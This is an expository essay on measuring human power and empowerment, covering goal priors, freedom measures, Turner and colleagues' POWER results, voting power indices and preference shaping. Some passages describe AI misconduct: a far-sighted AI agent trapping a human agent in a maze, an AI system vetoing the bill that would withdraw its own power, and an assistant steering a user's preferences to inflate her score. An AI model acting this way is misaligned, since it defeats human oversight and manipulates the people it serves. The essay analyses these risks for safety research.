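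On each menu, any two flats differ in exactly two respects. If all equally detailed features have the same positive weight, the first menu is worth more, because only it offers a lift. Expected compromise ranks the second menu higher. If all 16 combinations are equally likely to be the ideal and distance is the number of respects in which two flats differ, the average compromise is 1.125 on the first menu and 1 on the second. Someone who needs a lift would surely agree with the first ranking.

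### Measuring movement

Carter needs neither distances between options nor weights on features, because he identifies actions by where and when they take place. His book *A Measure of Freedom* was, according to Carter and Costella, the first book-length treatment of the problems of measuring overall freedom. Carter's full measure concerns which actions a person could physically perform together, but a simpler count shows how physical units help. Suppose a person can place an object anywhere in a volume $V$, and the measurer divides space into cells of volume $\varepsilon$. The person then has $V/\varepsilon$ options. Comparing two people gives

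$$\log_2 \frac{V_1}{\varepsilon} - \log_2 \frac{V_2}{\varepsilon} = \log_2 \frac{V_1}{V_2}.$$

Cell size cancels out, so a finer grid doesn't change the comparison. Colour makes no difference either, because a red bus and a blue bus carry the woman through the same space. Carter's approach therefore deals with the original example without needing information about what anyone wants.

The units matter again when actions differ greatly in scale. With cells a metre wide, a gag removes no options, because the mouth movements that speaking requires are smaller than a cell. With cells a millimetre wide, a mouth of 100 cubic centimetres contains 100,000 positions, but a garage of 30 cubic metres contains 30 billion, so locking the garage would remove far more freedom than the gag. Time also needs a unit. If people can choose a new position every minute instead of every two, the difference between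 them in bits doubles.

A designer can check how much a decision depends on how outcomes are divided into goals. In the council's case, improving the buses gives the woman more power if travelling by bus has more than about 55 per cent of the total weight, however many bus colours share that weight. The council could settle whether it does by asking passengers how much they value each service, without deciding whether a red bus and a blue bus are one goal or two.

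## How the prior decides which outcome variables dominate

The council's choice between trains and buses depends on the share of the total weight on travelling by bus. Whenever a change makes some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, a number like this determines whether measured power rises or falls. An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of prior can matter.

Suppose a designer tracks four outcome variables, meaning features of the world that a woman might want to change: how her phone's screen looks, whether she gets a medical treatment, whether she gets a job and whether her town passes a local law. The goal set has eight goals. Five are colour schemes for the screen, and the others are getting the treatment, getting the job and passing the law. She could live under either of two arrangements:

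- Under arrangement A, she can have any colour scheme for certain, but has only a 0.2 chance of reaching each of the other goals if she pursues it.
- Under arrangement B, the phone picks one of the five colour schemes at random, so she has a 0.2 chance of getting the one she wants. She has a 0.9 chance of reaching each of the other goals.

Let $w$ be the total weight on the five colour schemes. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discount, her weighted average capability is

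$$\text{A: } w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.8w, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.7w.$$

The designer considers four priors. The first gives equal weight to each goal, and the second gives equal weight to each variable. The third comes from an imaginary survey that gives 0.5 to the treatment, 0.3 to the job, 0.15 to the law and 0.01 to each colour scheme. The fourth is a simplicity prior in a language where describing a colour scheme takes 4 bits, the treatment or the job 6, and the law 7. Before normalisation, the five colour schemes have a total weight of $5 \times 2^{-4} \approx 0.313$ and the other three goals $2 \times 2^{-6} + 2^{-7} \approx 0.039$, so the colour schemes hold eight ninths of the total.

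| Prior | Weight on appearance | Score of A | Score of B | Moving from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per goal | 0.625 | **0.70** | 0.46 | +0.60 bits |
| Equal weight per variable | 0.25 | 0.40 | **0.73** | −0.86 bits |
| Imaginary survey | 0.05 | 0.24 | **0.87** | −1.85 bits |
| Simplicity | 0.89 | **0.91** | 0.28 | +1.71 bits |

Simplicity weights helped with the switchboard because an exact setting of seven switches takes many bits to describe. Here they make the problem worse, because a colour scheme is easier to describe than a medical treatment and so gets more weight.

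### The break-even weight

A and B tie when $0.2 + 0.8w = 0.9 - 0.7w$, which gives $w = 7/15$, or about 0.47. A scores higher above that weight and B below it. For any two arrangements, the designer can split the difference in scores between the outcome variables:

$$\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B) = \sum_{v} p_v\,\Delta_v.$$

Here $p_v$ is the total weight on the goals that concern variable $v$, and $\Delta_v$ is the prior-weighted average difference in capability across those goals. Each variable therefore contributes $p_v \Delta_v$ to the result. With equal weight per goal, appearance adds 0.50 to A's lead, while the treatment, the job and the law each subtract about 0.09. With the survey weights, appearance adds only 0.04 and the treatment alone subtracts 0.35.

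If capability rises by $a$ on one variable and falls by $b$ on every other variable, the break-even weight on that variable is $b/(a+b)$. If B gave the woman only a 0.3 chance of the treatment, the job and the law, $b$ would be 0.1 and A would score higher if appearance held more than a ninth of the weight. If two arrangements differed only in her influence over the law, the law would decide the comparison at any weight above zero.

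The exponent $\zeta$ matters much less in this example. At $\zeta = 2$, the break-even weight is about 0.45, and all four priors give the same ranking as before.

A designer might mix the survey weights with equal weights to protect goals that few respondents mentioned. If equal weights make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the mixture, appearance gets a weight of $0.05 + 0.575\lambda$, and B stays ahead until $\lambda$ passes about 0.72. With equal weights alone, B would fall behind as soon as the list contained a third colour scheme. But a mixture keeps B ahead for any number of colour schemes if $\lambda$ is below about 0.44 and the survey weights on appearance still total only 0.05.

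The prior can also change who counts as worst off. To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. Suppose one woman lives under A and another under B, and an AI system can give either of them a small fraction of a bit. At $\xi = 1$ and with equal weight per goal, a gain for the woman under B adds 1.5 times as much to $P$ as the same gain for the woman under A. With the survey weights, a gain for the woman under A adds 3.6 times as much. The system would help a different person in each case, although nothing about either woman's life had changed.

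### When every capability moves the same way

When any prior is allowed, A is sure to score at least as high as B only if no goal is harder to reach under A. If some goal is harder to reach under A, a prior with nearly all its weight on that goal would rank B higher. The choice of prior can therefore reverse the comparison exactly when people gain some capabilities and lose others.

The loss of influence over employers and governments that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could easily come with better entertainment and more personalised services from AI systems. A designer who gave every feature of those services its own equally weighted goal could report that people had gained power.

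Even when every capability falls, the prior affects the size of the loss. Suppose the woman lives under A, and a change cuts her capability from 1 to 0.9 for each colour scheme and from 0.2 to 0.05 for the other goals. She loses power under every prior, but the loss is 0.27 bits with equal weight per goal and 1.38 bits with the survey weights. Across all priors, it ranges from 0.15 to 2 bits. The prior makes no difference only if every capability shrinks by the same factor. If they all halve, for example, she loses exactly one bit at $\zeta = 1$, whatever the weights.

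### Means and ends

Money, time, energy and access to transport or the internet help people reach almost any goal. Suppose a woman's savings raise her chance of reaching each of a hundred goals by 0.1, while an operation would raise her chance of reaching one of them, good health, by 0.9. Her empowerment score is the sum of her chances of reaching each goal, weighted by the prior. The savings add 0.1 to her score under every prior, because the weights add up to one. The operation adds 0.9 times the weight on health. With equal weights that is 0.009, less than a tenth of what the savings add. If health has a weight of 0.3, the operation adds 0.27.

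A broad prior spreads its weight over many goals, so each particular end counts for very little. All-purpose means then rank higher by comparison, although their own value has not increased. Elicited priors concentrate weight on a few ends, such as health and family well-being, which Americans ranked highest in surveys. In this example, the operation overtakes the savings once health has more than a ninth of the weight.

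This matters most when people want to spend what they have. If the operation costs the woman all her savings, paying for it lowers her score by 0.091 under equal weights but raises it by 0.17 if health has a weight of 0.3. An AI system that maximised power under equal weights might discourage her from having the operation. It would have the same reason to discourage most other purchases, since each one serves a few goals and leaves less money for the rest.

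Money can count for even more when goals are combinations of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham think power in bits could plausibly grow in proportion to money if people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. Suppose each payment gives a person control over one more yes-or-no matter. Each payment then doubles the number of combinations the person can bring about, so ten payments add ten bits if all combinations have equal weight. If a survey shows that people care about only one of the ten matters, and the designer lists only that matter's two outcomes as goals, the payment for it adds one bit and the other nine add nothing.

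Under an elicited prior, money still counts because it helps people reach the goals they value. But surveys often list means alongside ends. If a survey lists "financial security" as a goal, money counts once for achieving it and again for the medical care it can buy. To avoid this double counting, a designer has to ask people how much they would value financial security if it did nothing for their other goals, which is hard to answer.

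### How well an agent could do on average

Research on AI agents explains more precisely why broad priors favour all-purpose means. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and give "money is power" as an example. They represent a goal as a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state of the world. Their measure, written POWER, averages over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

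$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward that an agent in state $s$ can expect, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front rescales the result so that it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

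Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With $n$ such states to choose from, POWER is $n/(n+1)$. It depends only on the number of options, as Arrow's measure does when all orderings are equally likely.

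Knowledge, too, is useful for many different goals. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that do not know the best way to reach each state. In one example, an agent has five possible final states. With the same random rewards, its POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the distribution. If only the dead end ever carries a reward, the dead end has the highest POWER. They therefore look for comparisons that hold for most distributions. To define "most", they take any distribution, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting distributions favour each state. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus some extra ones, at least as many of these distributions favour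 it as favour the other state. This is because swapping the rewards between the matching options turns each distribution that favours the state with fewer options into one that favours the state with more.

Applying the same count to the woman's eight goals shows its limits. If we keep the weights from the imaginary survey but shuffle them among the goals, there are 336 ways to place the three large weights. A scores higher than B in 270 of them, but much lower when the weights are where the respondents put them. Averaged over all the shuffles, A scores 0.70 and B 0.46, the same as when every goal has equal weight. Counting shuffled priors is therefore another way of weighting the goals equally.

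Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every shuffled distribution equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They also note that designers usually try to give an AI system a good reward function, so its goal is not arbitrary. Their result supports the claim that agents with many different goals would benefit from the same means, but it doesn't show how much those means matter to people whose goals we know something about.

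### Two agents in a maze

All-purpose means can also bring people and AI systems into conflict. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) measured the POWER of two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, in a maze of 31 cells. They first trained the human agent to do well under many reward functions without an optimised AI agent present. Then they held the human agent's behaviour fixed and trained the AI agent to do as well as it could, because they assumed that AI systems will learn much faster than people. The human agent's POWER is how well its fixed behaviour does, on average, in the presence of the trained AI agent.

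Each agent could be in any cell, which gave $31 \times 31 = 961$ pairs of positions. The two agents' reward functions were unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation between the agents' POWER across these pairs. A negative correlation means that positions giving one agent more POWER tended to give the other less.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
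| Short-sighted agents ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions, where they had several available moves, and far-sighted agents had the most near the centre of the maze. A discount factor also weights rewards, by how soon they arrive. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the next step gets 90 per cent of the weight, while at $\gamma = 0.99$, about half of the weight falls on rewards more than 69 steps away.

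Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI agent gained the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. When agents can share a cell, neither can block the other, so the AI agent's position affects the human agent only because rewards depend on where both of them are, as if people cared as much about an AI system's exact location as about their own. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, its POWER would be the same wherever the other stood, and the correlation across all 961 pairs would be zero. The negative correlations in the first column therefore come from the goals the prior allows, while those in the second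 column also come from agents physically blocking each other.

The relationship between the two agents' goals also matters. On a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation was about −0.5 when the reward functions were unrelated and 1 when they were identical. It reached zero when the two agents had identical reward functions in about a fifth of cases and unrelated ones in the rest. A goal prior for several people can miss this relationship if, for example, it comes from a survey that records how many people want a house by the sea but not whether they all want the same house.

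In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos studies games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. A player's POWER is the reward they could expect from responding as well as possible to the others' current strategies. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER adds up to at least the fixed total of their rewards, and equals it only when no player could do better by changing their own strategy.

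Adding up people's power one person at a time can give a total that they could never all use at once. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player can get 1 point by continuing to show heads and the second can get 1 point by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0, so the total is 0. Broad priors make this kind of adding up more likely to distort a measure, because they base so much of the score on means that people compete for.

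### Fifty thousand random situations

None of these studies compares an uninformed prior with an elicited one, and neither does Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' simulation, which ranked 50,000 random situations by capacity and individual power. They also compared capacity with goal revelation, the amount an onlooker could learn about a person's goal. In 57.8 per cent of the groups of 50 situations, the same situation ranked highest on both capacity and goal revelation.

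Picking at random would give a match only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they liken it to a coin flip. The misses were also usually close. On average, the situation with the highest goal revelation had more capacity than about 98 per cent of its group. But agreement fell as the situations became more complex, with the rank correlation between the two measures dropping from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

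The simulation used only one goal prior, which weighted the five outcomes equally. It therefore shows how much the choice of measure matters under that prior, but not how much changing the prior would matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that their set-up favours agreement, because every outcome is a goal and no influence is wasted. If an elicited prior put almost no weight on some outcomes, influence over those outcomes would be mostly wasted.

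A short calculation gives some idea of how much the prior would matter. Suppose that, across many situations, capability varies equally for every goal and any two goals' capabilities have the same correlation $\rho$. At $\zeta = 1$, the correlation between the scores under two priors $p$ and $q$ is then

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sum_g p(g)q(g) + \rho}{\sqrt{\big[(1-\rho)\sum_g p(g)^2 + \rho\big]\big[(1-\rho)\sum_g q(g)^2 + \rho\big]}}.$$

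The table applies this to three of the priors on the woman's eight goals.

| Priors compared | Capabilities unrelated ($\rho = 0$) | Partly related ($\rho = 0.5$) | Always move together ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per goal and survey | 0.59 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Equal per goal and simplicity | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Survey and simplicity | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1 |

Almost any prior works when capabilities rise and fall together. This is often true when comparing rich and poor people, because money helps with most goals. The prior matters far more when an AI system gives people more control over some things and less over others, as in the choice between A and B.

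## Voting power: influence measured with and without preferences

A vote on a single bill has only two outcomes, so nobody has to decide how many goals to list. This makes voting a simple setting for comparing measures of influence that use preferences with measures that ignore them, and political scientists have argued about the two for decades. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the first systematic measure in 1946. Few people noticed, and *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how others kept reinventing it. The American lawyer John Banzhaf did so in 1965, and the measure is now usually named after Penrose, Banzhaf or both.

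### The chance of being decisive

Penrose began with success. If each of $n$ voters says yes or no, they can vote in $2^n$ different ways. Let $r$ be the share of these in which a given voter ends up on the winning side. Someone whose vote never matters still wins half the time by luck, so Penrose removed the luck:

$$\psi = 2r - 1.$$

Felsenthal and Machover (2003) explain in *A Priori Voting Power* that $\psi$ is also the chance that the voter is decisive when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. A voter is decisive if changing their vote would change the result.

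Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass.

| Votes held | Chance of passing if they vote yes | Chance of passing if they vote no | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 49 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The largest shareholder is decisive whenever at least one of the others votes yes. Each of the others is decisive only when the largest votes yes and the remaining shareholder votes no. The shareholder with 49 votes therefore has no more power than the one with a single vote.

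These figures can also serve as prices. Suppose an outsider who knows nothing about the shareholders' opinions will gain £1 million if the motion passes and lose £1 million if it fails. Controlling the largest shareholder's votes would be worth up to £750,000 to the outsider, and controlling either of the other holdings up to £250,000.

Voting weights misled the founders of the European Economic Community in much the same way. In 1958, its Council of Ministers gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with 12 needed to pass a proposal. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the outcome.

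The smallest shareholder's power depends on how the other two vote, even when the company's rules stay the same. Suppose the two large shareholders always disagree, while the small one still tosses a coin. The small shareholder is then decisive whenever the largest votes yes, so the chance of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If the two large shareholders always agree, the chance falls to 0.

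### Neutral judges and fair coins

In *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, Sher proves that when neutral judges, who value a menu without favouring any outcome, compare a voter's freedom in two elections, their consensus coincides with Banzhaf power. A vote is a choice between two lotteries. For the smallest shareholder, voting yes gives the motion a 1/2 chance of passing and voting no gives it a 1/4 chance. This is equivalent to choosing the result freely a quarter of the time and having no say otherwise. Neutral judges give no credit for a result the voter can't affect, whichever result it is, so they count only the quarter of the time when the voter chooses.

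Weighting the two goals equally gives the same figure. The smallest shareholder has a capability of 1/2 for passing the motion and 3/4 for blocking it. The average is 5/8, which is Penrose's $r$, and $2 \times 5/8 - 1 = 1/4$.

Unequal weights could change which voting rule gives people more power. Suppose three people with one vote each must choose between deciding by majority and requiring unanimity:

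| Rule | Capability for passing a bill | Capability for blocking a bill | Equally weighted average | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/4 | 1 | 0.625 | 1/4 |

Majority voting scores higher when the power to block action and the power to initiate it have equal weight, but unanimity scores higher when blocking has more than two thirds of the weight. People who mostly fear bad laws could reasonably prefer unanimity. The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of these two powers in 1971, and Felsenthal and Machover consider the distinction extremely useful for the European Union, where one may matter more than the other.

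The coin-flip model also applies equal weights to the other voters, assuming that each is as likely to want the bill passed as blocked, whatever their colleagues want, and votes accordingly. In this sense it is the voting counterpart of an equally weighted goal prior. The other voters' weights determine how likely each pattern of votes is, which we can compare with real elections. But the equal weights for the voter whose power we are measuring are a scoring rule, so no evidence about that voter's wishes can refute them.

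The chance of being decisive can also be misleading even if everyone votes by tossing a coin. Sher describes an election in which one candidate wins if Ann and Bob cast matching votes and the other wins if their votes differ. Either voter could always change the winner by voting differently, so both are decisive every time. But if Bob tosses a coin, each candidate has an even chance however Ann votes, so she has no control over the result. Ordinary two-candidate elections avoid this problem because voting for a candidate never makes that candidate lose. With three or more serious candidates, the problem is hard to avoid, and Sher proves that the chance of being decisive is then only an upper limit on voting power.

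### What the rules alone confer

Felsenthal and Machover know that governments do not vote at random. Under the 1995 rules, the four largest members of the European Union each had ten votes in the Council, but nobody expected them to have equal influence, because some had better diplomats and some cared more about a given proposal. Their equal weights gave them formal equality, which Felsenthal and Machover compare to equality before the law.

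"A priori" voting power is the power that comes from the voting rule alone. It is measured by ignoring everything known about the voters and the bills and counting all possible patterns of votes equally. Proponents of this measure think anyone who designs or assesses a constitution needs it, because a constitution should not give a country extra votes to make up for unpopular opinions. They also use it as a benchmark. If a country is decisive much less often than the rule alone would imply, the gap shows how much influence it loses through its isolation.

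Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis (1999) argue in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that power indices either ignore governments' policy preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argue that no index can capture the strategy involved in European lawmaking, where the power to set the agenda moves between institutions.

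A committee of seven illustrates the objection about preferences. Its members sit on a line from left to right, five votes are needed to pass a proposal, and the current policy lies to the left of them all. A new proposal lies between the fifth and sixth members. The two members furthest to the left prefer the current policy, the four furthest to the right prefer the proposal, and the third from the left is equally far from both, so the proposal passes only if that member votes for it. If every member instead voted by tossing a fair coin, all seven would have the same chance of being decisive, 15/64, or about 23 per cent. Someone lobbying the committee would ignore that figure and try to persuade the third member.

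Felsenthal and Machover concede that a priori power, which ignores preferences, does not describe the current influence of known voters on known issues. They respond to the objection about procedure by saying that their theory can combine several bodies into one composite rule, and that the long negotiations before a Council vote work like a series of straw polls held with the formal rule in mind. This response is less convincing, since a body that chooses which proposals are considered can shape the result without casting a decisive vote.

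Other researchers responded by building preferences into the index. In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed a "strategic" index that predicts how self-interested players would act and measures how close the outcomes come to what each player wants. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg later defended the idea in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011). Nurmi, in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, objects that indices of this kind can mislead as badly as the classic ones. For example, if Luxembourg had agreed with the majority on every proposal in 1958, it would have got everything it wanted without having any power.

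The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. In *Myths and meanings of voting power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) show that the strategic measures generalise Banzhaf's. They think any sound theory of actual power should give the a priori figure when nothing is known about preferences.

### Whose preferences?

In a chapter of *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham, 2004), Braham and the economist Manfred Holler argue that a preference-based power index is impossible. Power is an ability to bring about outcomes, and people can have an ability without wanting to use it. A slave who always wants what the master wants will always be satisfied, but has no power. They conclude that a person's power depends on the strategies open to them, not on which one they would choose.

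Braham and Holler illustrate the dispute with a voting rule that gives the same winning combinations as the shareholder example. Suppose the largest shareholder offers one of the others a tiny share of the profits in return for support. A rational shareholder accepts, because refusing would bring nothing. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén had concluded from this that the two smaller shareholders are more or less powerless. Braham and Holler reply that both can still turn a winning side into a losing one, even if neither would find it worthwhile.

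The disagreement is partly about which goals count. If the goal is to pass the motion, either smaller shareholder can achieve it half the time when the others vote by coin toss. If the goal is a fair share of the profits, both have almost no ability to get it. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as influence over a decision from power as a share of a prize. The older Shapley–Shubik index treats power as the expected share of a prize and gives the three shareholders 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

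Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that Braham and Holler cannot exclude preferences from a measure of power, because what a person can do depends partly on other people's preferences. Those people may also respond to what they think the person wants. For instance, if foreign governments suspect that a dictator wants to build weapons, they will sell him fewer chemicals and machine parts, so his oil money gives him less power.

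Such reactions can reduce a shareholder's control over the result. Suppose again that the two large shareholders always disagree. If this is a coincidence, changing the largest shareholder's vote doesn't affect the other's, and the largest is decisive 3/4 of the time. But if the holder of 49 votes waits to see how the largest votes and then does the opposite, a yes vote from the largest passes the motion only if the smallest shareholder also votes yes, which has a 1/2 chance. A no vote still blocks it, so the largest shareholder's control falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

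Napel and Widgrén also doubt that anyone can separate constraints from preferences. Braham and Holler would treat a phobia of lifts as a limit on what a person can do, but would not treat a strong wish to take the stairs for exercise that way. Napel and Widgrén point out that a strong aversion shades into a phobia. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy afraid of the magistrate as from one in chains.

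But they agree with Braham and Holler that the satisfaction a person gets from an outcome is not power over it. Braham and Holler say they do not address the role of other people's preferences. Their position therefore allows a measure that excludes a person's own wants from the weights but uses the best available evidence about how others would react. Attainment capability is such a measure, whereas studies of whether policy follows public opinion, such as Gilens and Page's, start from what people currently want.

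### Are large elections closer?

Treating votes as fair coin tosses gives a precise prediction about real elections. With $n$ voters, each party's vote share has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. In a state with a million voters, the margin between two parties would nearly always be under 0.2 percentage points. The chance that one vote is decisive would be about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, so making the electorate 100 times larger would reduce that chance by a factor of only ten.

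Forecasters usually assume that their uncertainty about a party's vote share does not shrink as the electorate grows. If they expect a party to win 52 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points, the chance that one vote is decisive among $n$ voters is about $10.6/n$.

| Number of voters | Chance of being decisive with fair coins | Chance of being decisive under the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 940 |
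| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 94,000 |

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested which pattern fits the results of US presidential elections in every state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the winning margin is proportional to $n^{\alpha}$. If votes were fair coin flips, $\alpha$ would be −0.5, and if margins did not depend on size, it would be 0. The best fit was −0.16. In elections for both houses of US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments, $\alpha$ was also closer to 0 than to −0.5. Larger elections had slightly smaller margins, but the decrease was much less than the coin-flip model predicts.

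Gelman and colleagues used a simulation to show why. For each presidential election, they shifted the vote in every congressional district by the same amount to make the national result a tie, then assigned the districts to states at random. This removed any tendency for a whole state, region or country to swing together, and $\alpha$ became −0.494, almost exactly what the model predicts. Real voters read the same news and live through the same recessions, so adding more of them does not make their choices average out.

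The result matters for how many votes to give large states and countries. California had 38 times as many people as Vermont in 2000. If every state had votes in proportion to its number of voters, a California voter would be about six times as powerful as a Vermont voter under the coin-flip model, but only about 1.4 times as powerful under the pattern that Gelman and colleagues found. Penrose recommended that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as one of 4 million. Under the pattern Gelman and colleagues found, the ratio would be about 63, and they consider the proportional ratio of 100 basically fair.

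Defenders of the measure had already answered that it was not a forecast. Leech (2003) argues in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that the approach shows how voting systems behave and is more general than its critics think. In a passage that Gelman and colleagues quote, Leech justifies counting every pattern of votes on the grounds that each member has the right to choose how to vote. Felsenthal and Machover add that nobody can predict which countries will side together decades from now, so treating all patterns as equally likely gives the best long-term estimate available.

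Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political loyalties, and they do not propose giving Utah extra votes for reliably voting Republican. But they argue that a rule for general use should fit the patterns that recur across elections, and point out that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes equally.

A committee of 101 people deciding by majority shows this. If every combination of votes is equally likely, each member has about an 8 per cent chance of being decisive. If instead every number of yes votes among the other 100 members is equally likely, from 0 to 100, the chance of an even split, and so of being decisive, is 1 in 101. Both assumptions treat the members alike, but they differ in what they count as one case, which is the same problem that arose with red and blue buses.

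Felsenthal and Machover would choose the combinations, because these are the separate events that cannot be divided further. That is a clear convention for comparing rules, but it gives no reason to expect real votes to follow it. The evidence from elections therefore undermines treating votes as fair coin flips when making long-term estimates. It also undermines Penrose's advice on how many votes each nation should have, if the aim is to give their citizens equal influence in practice. The finding that Luxembourg's vote was worthless in 1958 still stands, because it holds however the other countries vote.

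Describing actual influence takes far more data. Robert Thomson studied more than 300 controversial issues in the European Union. He compared the demands of the institutions and member states with the decisions reached, and tested competing expectations about how power was distributed among them.

### When the rules can change

The distinction between judging a constitution and describing present influence also applies to AI systems that help make decisions. If a town council has three members and decides by majority, each has a 1/2 chance of being decisive. The council then lets an AI system reject any bill it passes. If we treat the system as a fourth voter who tosses a coin, each councillor's chance falls to 1/4, while the system's is 1/2. If the system in fact rejects only one bill in twenty, each councillor's chance is 0.475, and the council has lost little influence so far.

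Both figures are useful. The lower one measures how much authority the council has handed over, and the higher one measures how much difference the handover makes now. A town that tracked only the higher figure would see almost no change until the system began to reject more bills, and by then the authority might be harder to take back.

The a priori approach works best when rules stay fixed for long periods. The Council of Ministers used only five sets of voting weights between 1958 and 2003, and member states had to agree on each change. By contrast, a company that supplies an AI system could use a software update to change what the system is allowed to do. If there is a 30 per cent chance that, before the next vote, the supplier will give the system the power to reject bills, a councillor's chance of being decisive is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.425$. But someone has to estimate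 the 30 per cent from what the supplier wants and how it has behaved, the kind of information the a priori approach sets aside. Napel and Widgrén make a similar point about governments. An American president's power to veto bills does not depend on wanting to use it, but a particular person has that power only because of earlier choices by the candidate and the voters.

A measure for such cases has to cover control over the rules as well as over ordinary decisions. Suppose two towns have both given an AI system the power to reject bills. In the first, the council can withdraw that power by a simple majority, but in the second, the system can also reject the bill to withdraw it. If the councillors and the system all decide by fair coin flips, each councillor has a 1/4 chance of being decisive on ordinary bills in both towns. On a bill to withdraw the system's power, the chance is 1/2 in the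 first town and 1/4 in the second. If the system always rejects such a bill, the chance in the second town is zero.

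## When AI systems shape the preferences being measured

An AI system can change what people want as well as what they can do. If a measure of empowerment weights goals using surveys or behaviour, a change in what people want alters the score even when they can do exactly what they could before. An elicited prior is endogenous if the system being assessed helped shape it.

Write $p_t(g)$ for the weight that a survey in year $t$ gives to goal $g$, and $C_t(g)$ for a person's capability to reach it. With $\zeta = 1$, the score is the weighted average of the capabilities, and its change from one year to the next has two parts:

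$$\underbrace{\sum_g p_t(g)\big[C_{t+1}(g) - C_t(g)\big]}_{\text{change in what the person can do}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_g \big[p_{t+1}(g) - p_t(g)\big]\,C_{t+1}(g)}_{\text{change in the weights}}.$$

If $p_{t+1}$ depends on what the system did in year $t$, the system can make the second part positive without raising any capability.

Suppose the woman with eight goals lives under arrangement A, which gives her full control over her phone's colour scheme but little over anything else. With the imaginary survey's weight of 0.05 on appearance, she scores 0.24. Over the next year, her assistant keeps steering their conversations towards the look of her phone, and a new survey then gives appearance a weight of 0.60. Her score rises to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.68$, a gain of 1.5 bits, even though her chances of getting the treatment, the job and the law are still 0.2.

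A system trained to raise the score might do so more easily by persuading her than by helping her. Raising all three of those chances from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.095 to her original score, and shifting 12 percentage points of weight onto appearance would add about as much. If she came to care only about colour schemes, she would score 0 bits, the same as someone who can reach every goal.

The new weights also reverse the ranking of A and arrangement B, which gave her a 0.9 chance of achieving each of the three important goals. B scored 0.87 and A scored 0.24 under the old weights, but A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.48 under the new ones. Someone who looked only at the latest survey would conclude that she should stay under A.

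### Sour grapes

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before AI assistants existed. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable, is about people who stop wanting what they cannot have. In Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, and the person would still choose the lost option if it became available again. Amartya Sen worried about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to want very little. A measure based only on whether they get what they want could rate them as well off.

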